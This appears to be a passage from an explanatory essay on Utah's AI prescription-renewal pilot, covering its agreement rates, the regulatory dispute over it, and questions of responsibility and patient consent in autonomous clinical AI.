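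Utah's AI system for renewing prescriptions covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors review its decisions for the first 250 patients, and it passes some cases to a human. It can only renew drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Its task is therefore much narrower than that of a learned treatment policy, which may choose a treatment no clinician has considered for the patient.

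Current practice also harms some patients, who run out of medicine because they cannot find or afford an appointment. A quick renewal may be better for them than waiting for a careful review they never get.

The early results are less impressive than the company's claims. Doctronic told Deseret News (2026) that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations.

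A disagreement does not prove that the system was wrong, and the sample was small. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. Doctors were still checking the system's work at the time, so the figures measure agreement under supervision and do not show what happens to patients without it.

On April 20, 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the system should need access to a patient's health record. It weighed the advantages of access against the fact that doctors often renew prescriptions with limited information. A missing diagnosis or a drug from another doctor could make a routine renewal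 dangerous. Comparing the system with ordinary practice is therefore fair only if doctors have no other way to find out, such as asking the patient or calling a colleague.

### Responsibility and consent

In the Shanghai trials, a doctor could reject each dose, so an identifiable person had accepted every dose given. When a system acts alone, hospitals have to decide in advance who monitors it, who investigates a bad outcome and who can switch it off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that studies repeatedly call for named owners, reporting channels and a process for retiring failing models, but it found little direct evidence of how health organizations handle these tasks.

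The dispute in Utah is partly about the same problem at the state level. The AI office approved the pilot, but the licensing board, which normally oversees doctors, argues that it is best placed to judge such a program. If a renewal harms a patient, the company and the state will both have helped allow it, and there may be no individual doctor who made the decision.

Consent also depends on what a system is allowed to do. An ethics committee allowed Wang and colleagues to use past records without asking patients, but they obtained written consent from everyone whose treatment the system could influence. Silent running falls between these cases because it uses patients' data while they are in hospital but does not affect their treatment. The kidney team found that patients did not know how the model would be used in their care and took this into account when designing the final version.

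People who use closed-loop insulin at home can choose the device, watch their glucose and turn the system off, but a patient in septic shock usually can't do any of these things. To automate part of that patient's treatment, a hospital would need consent from the family or an ethics board's permission to proceed without it. Either would be harder to get than in VASSPR if the policy recommended unusual doses.
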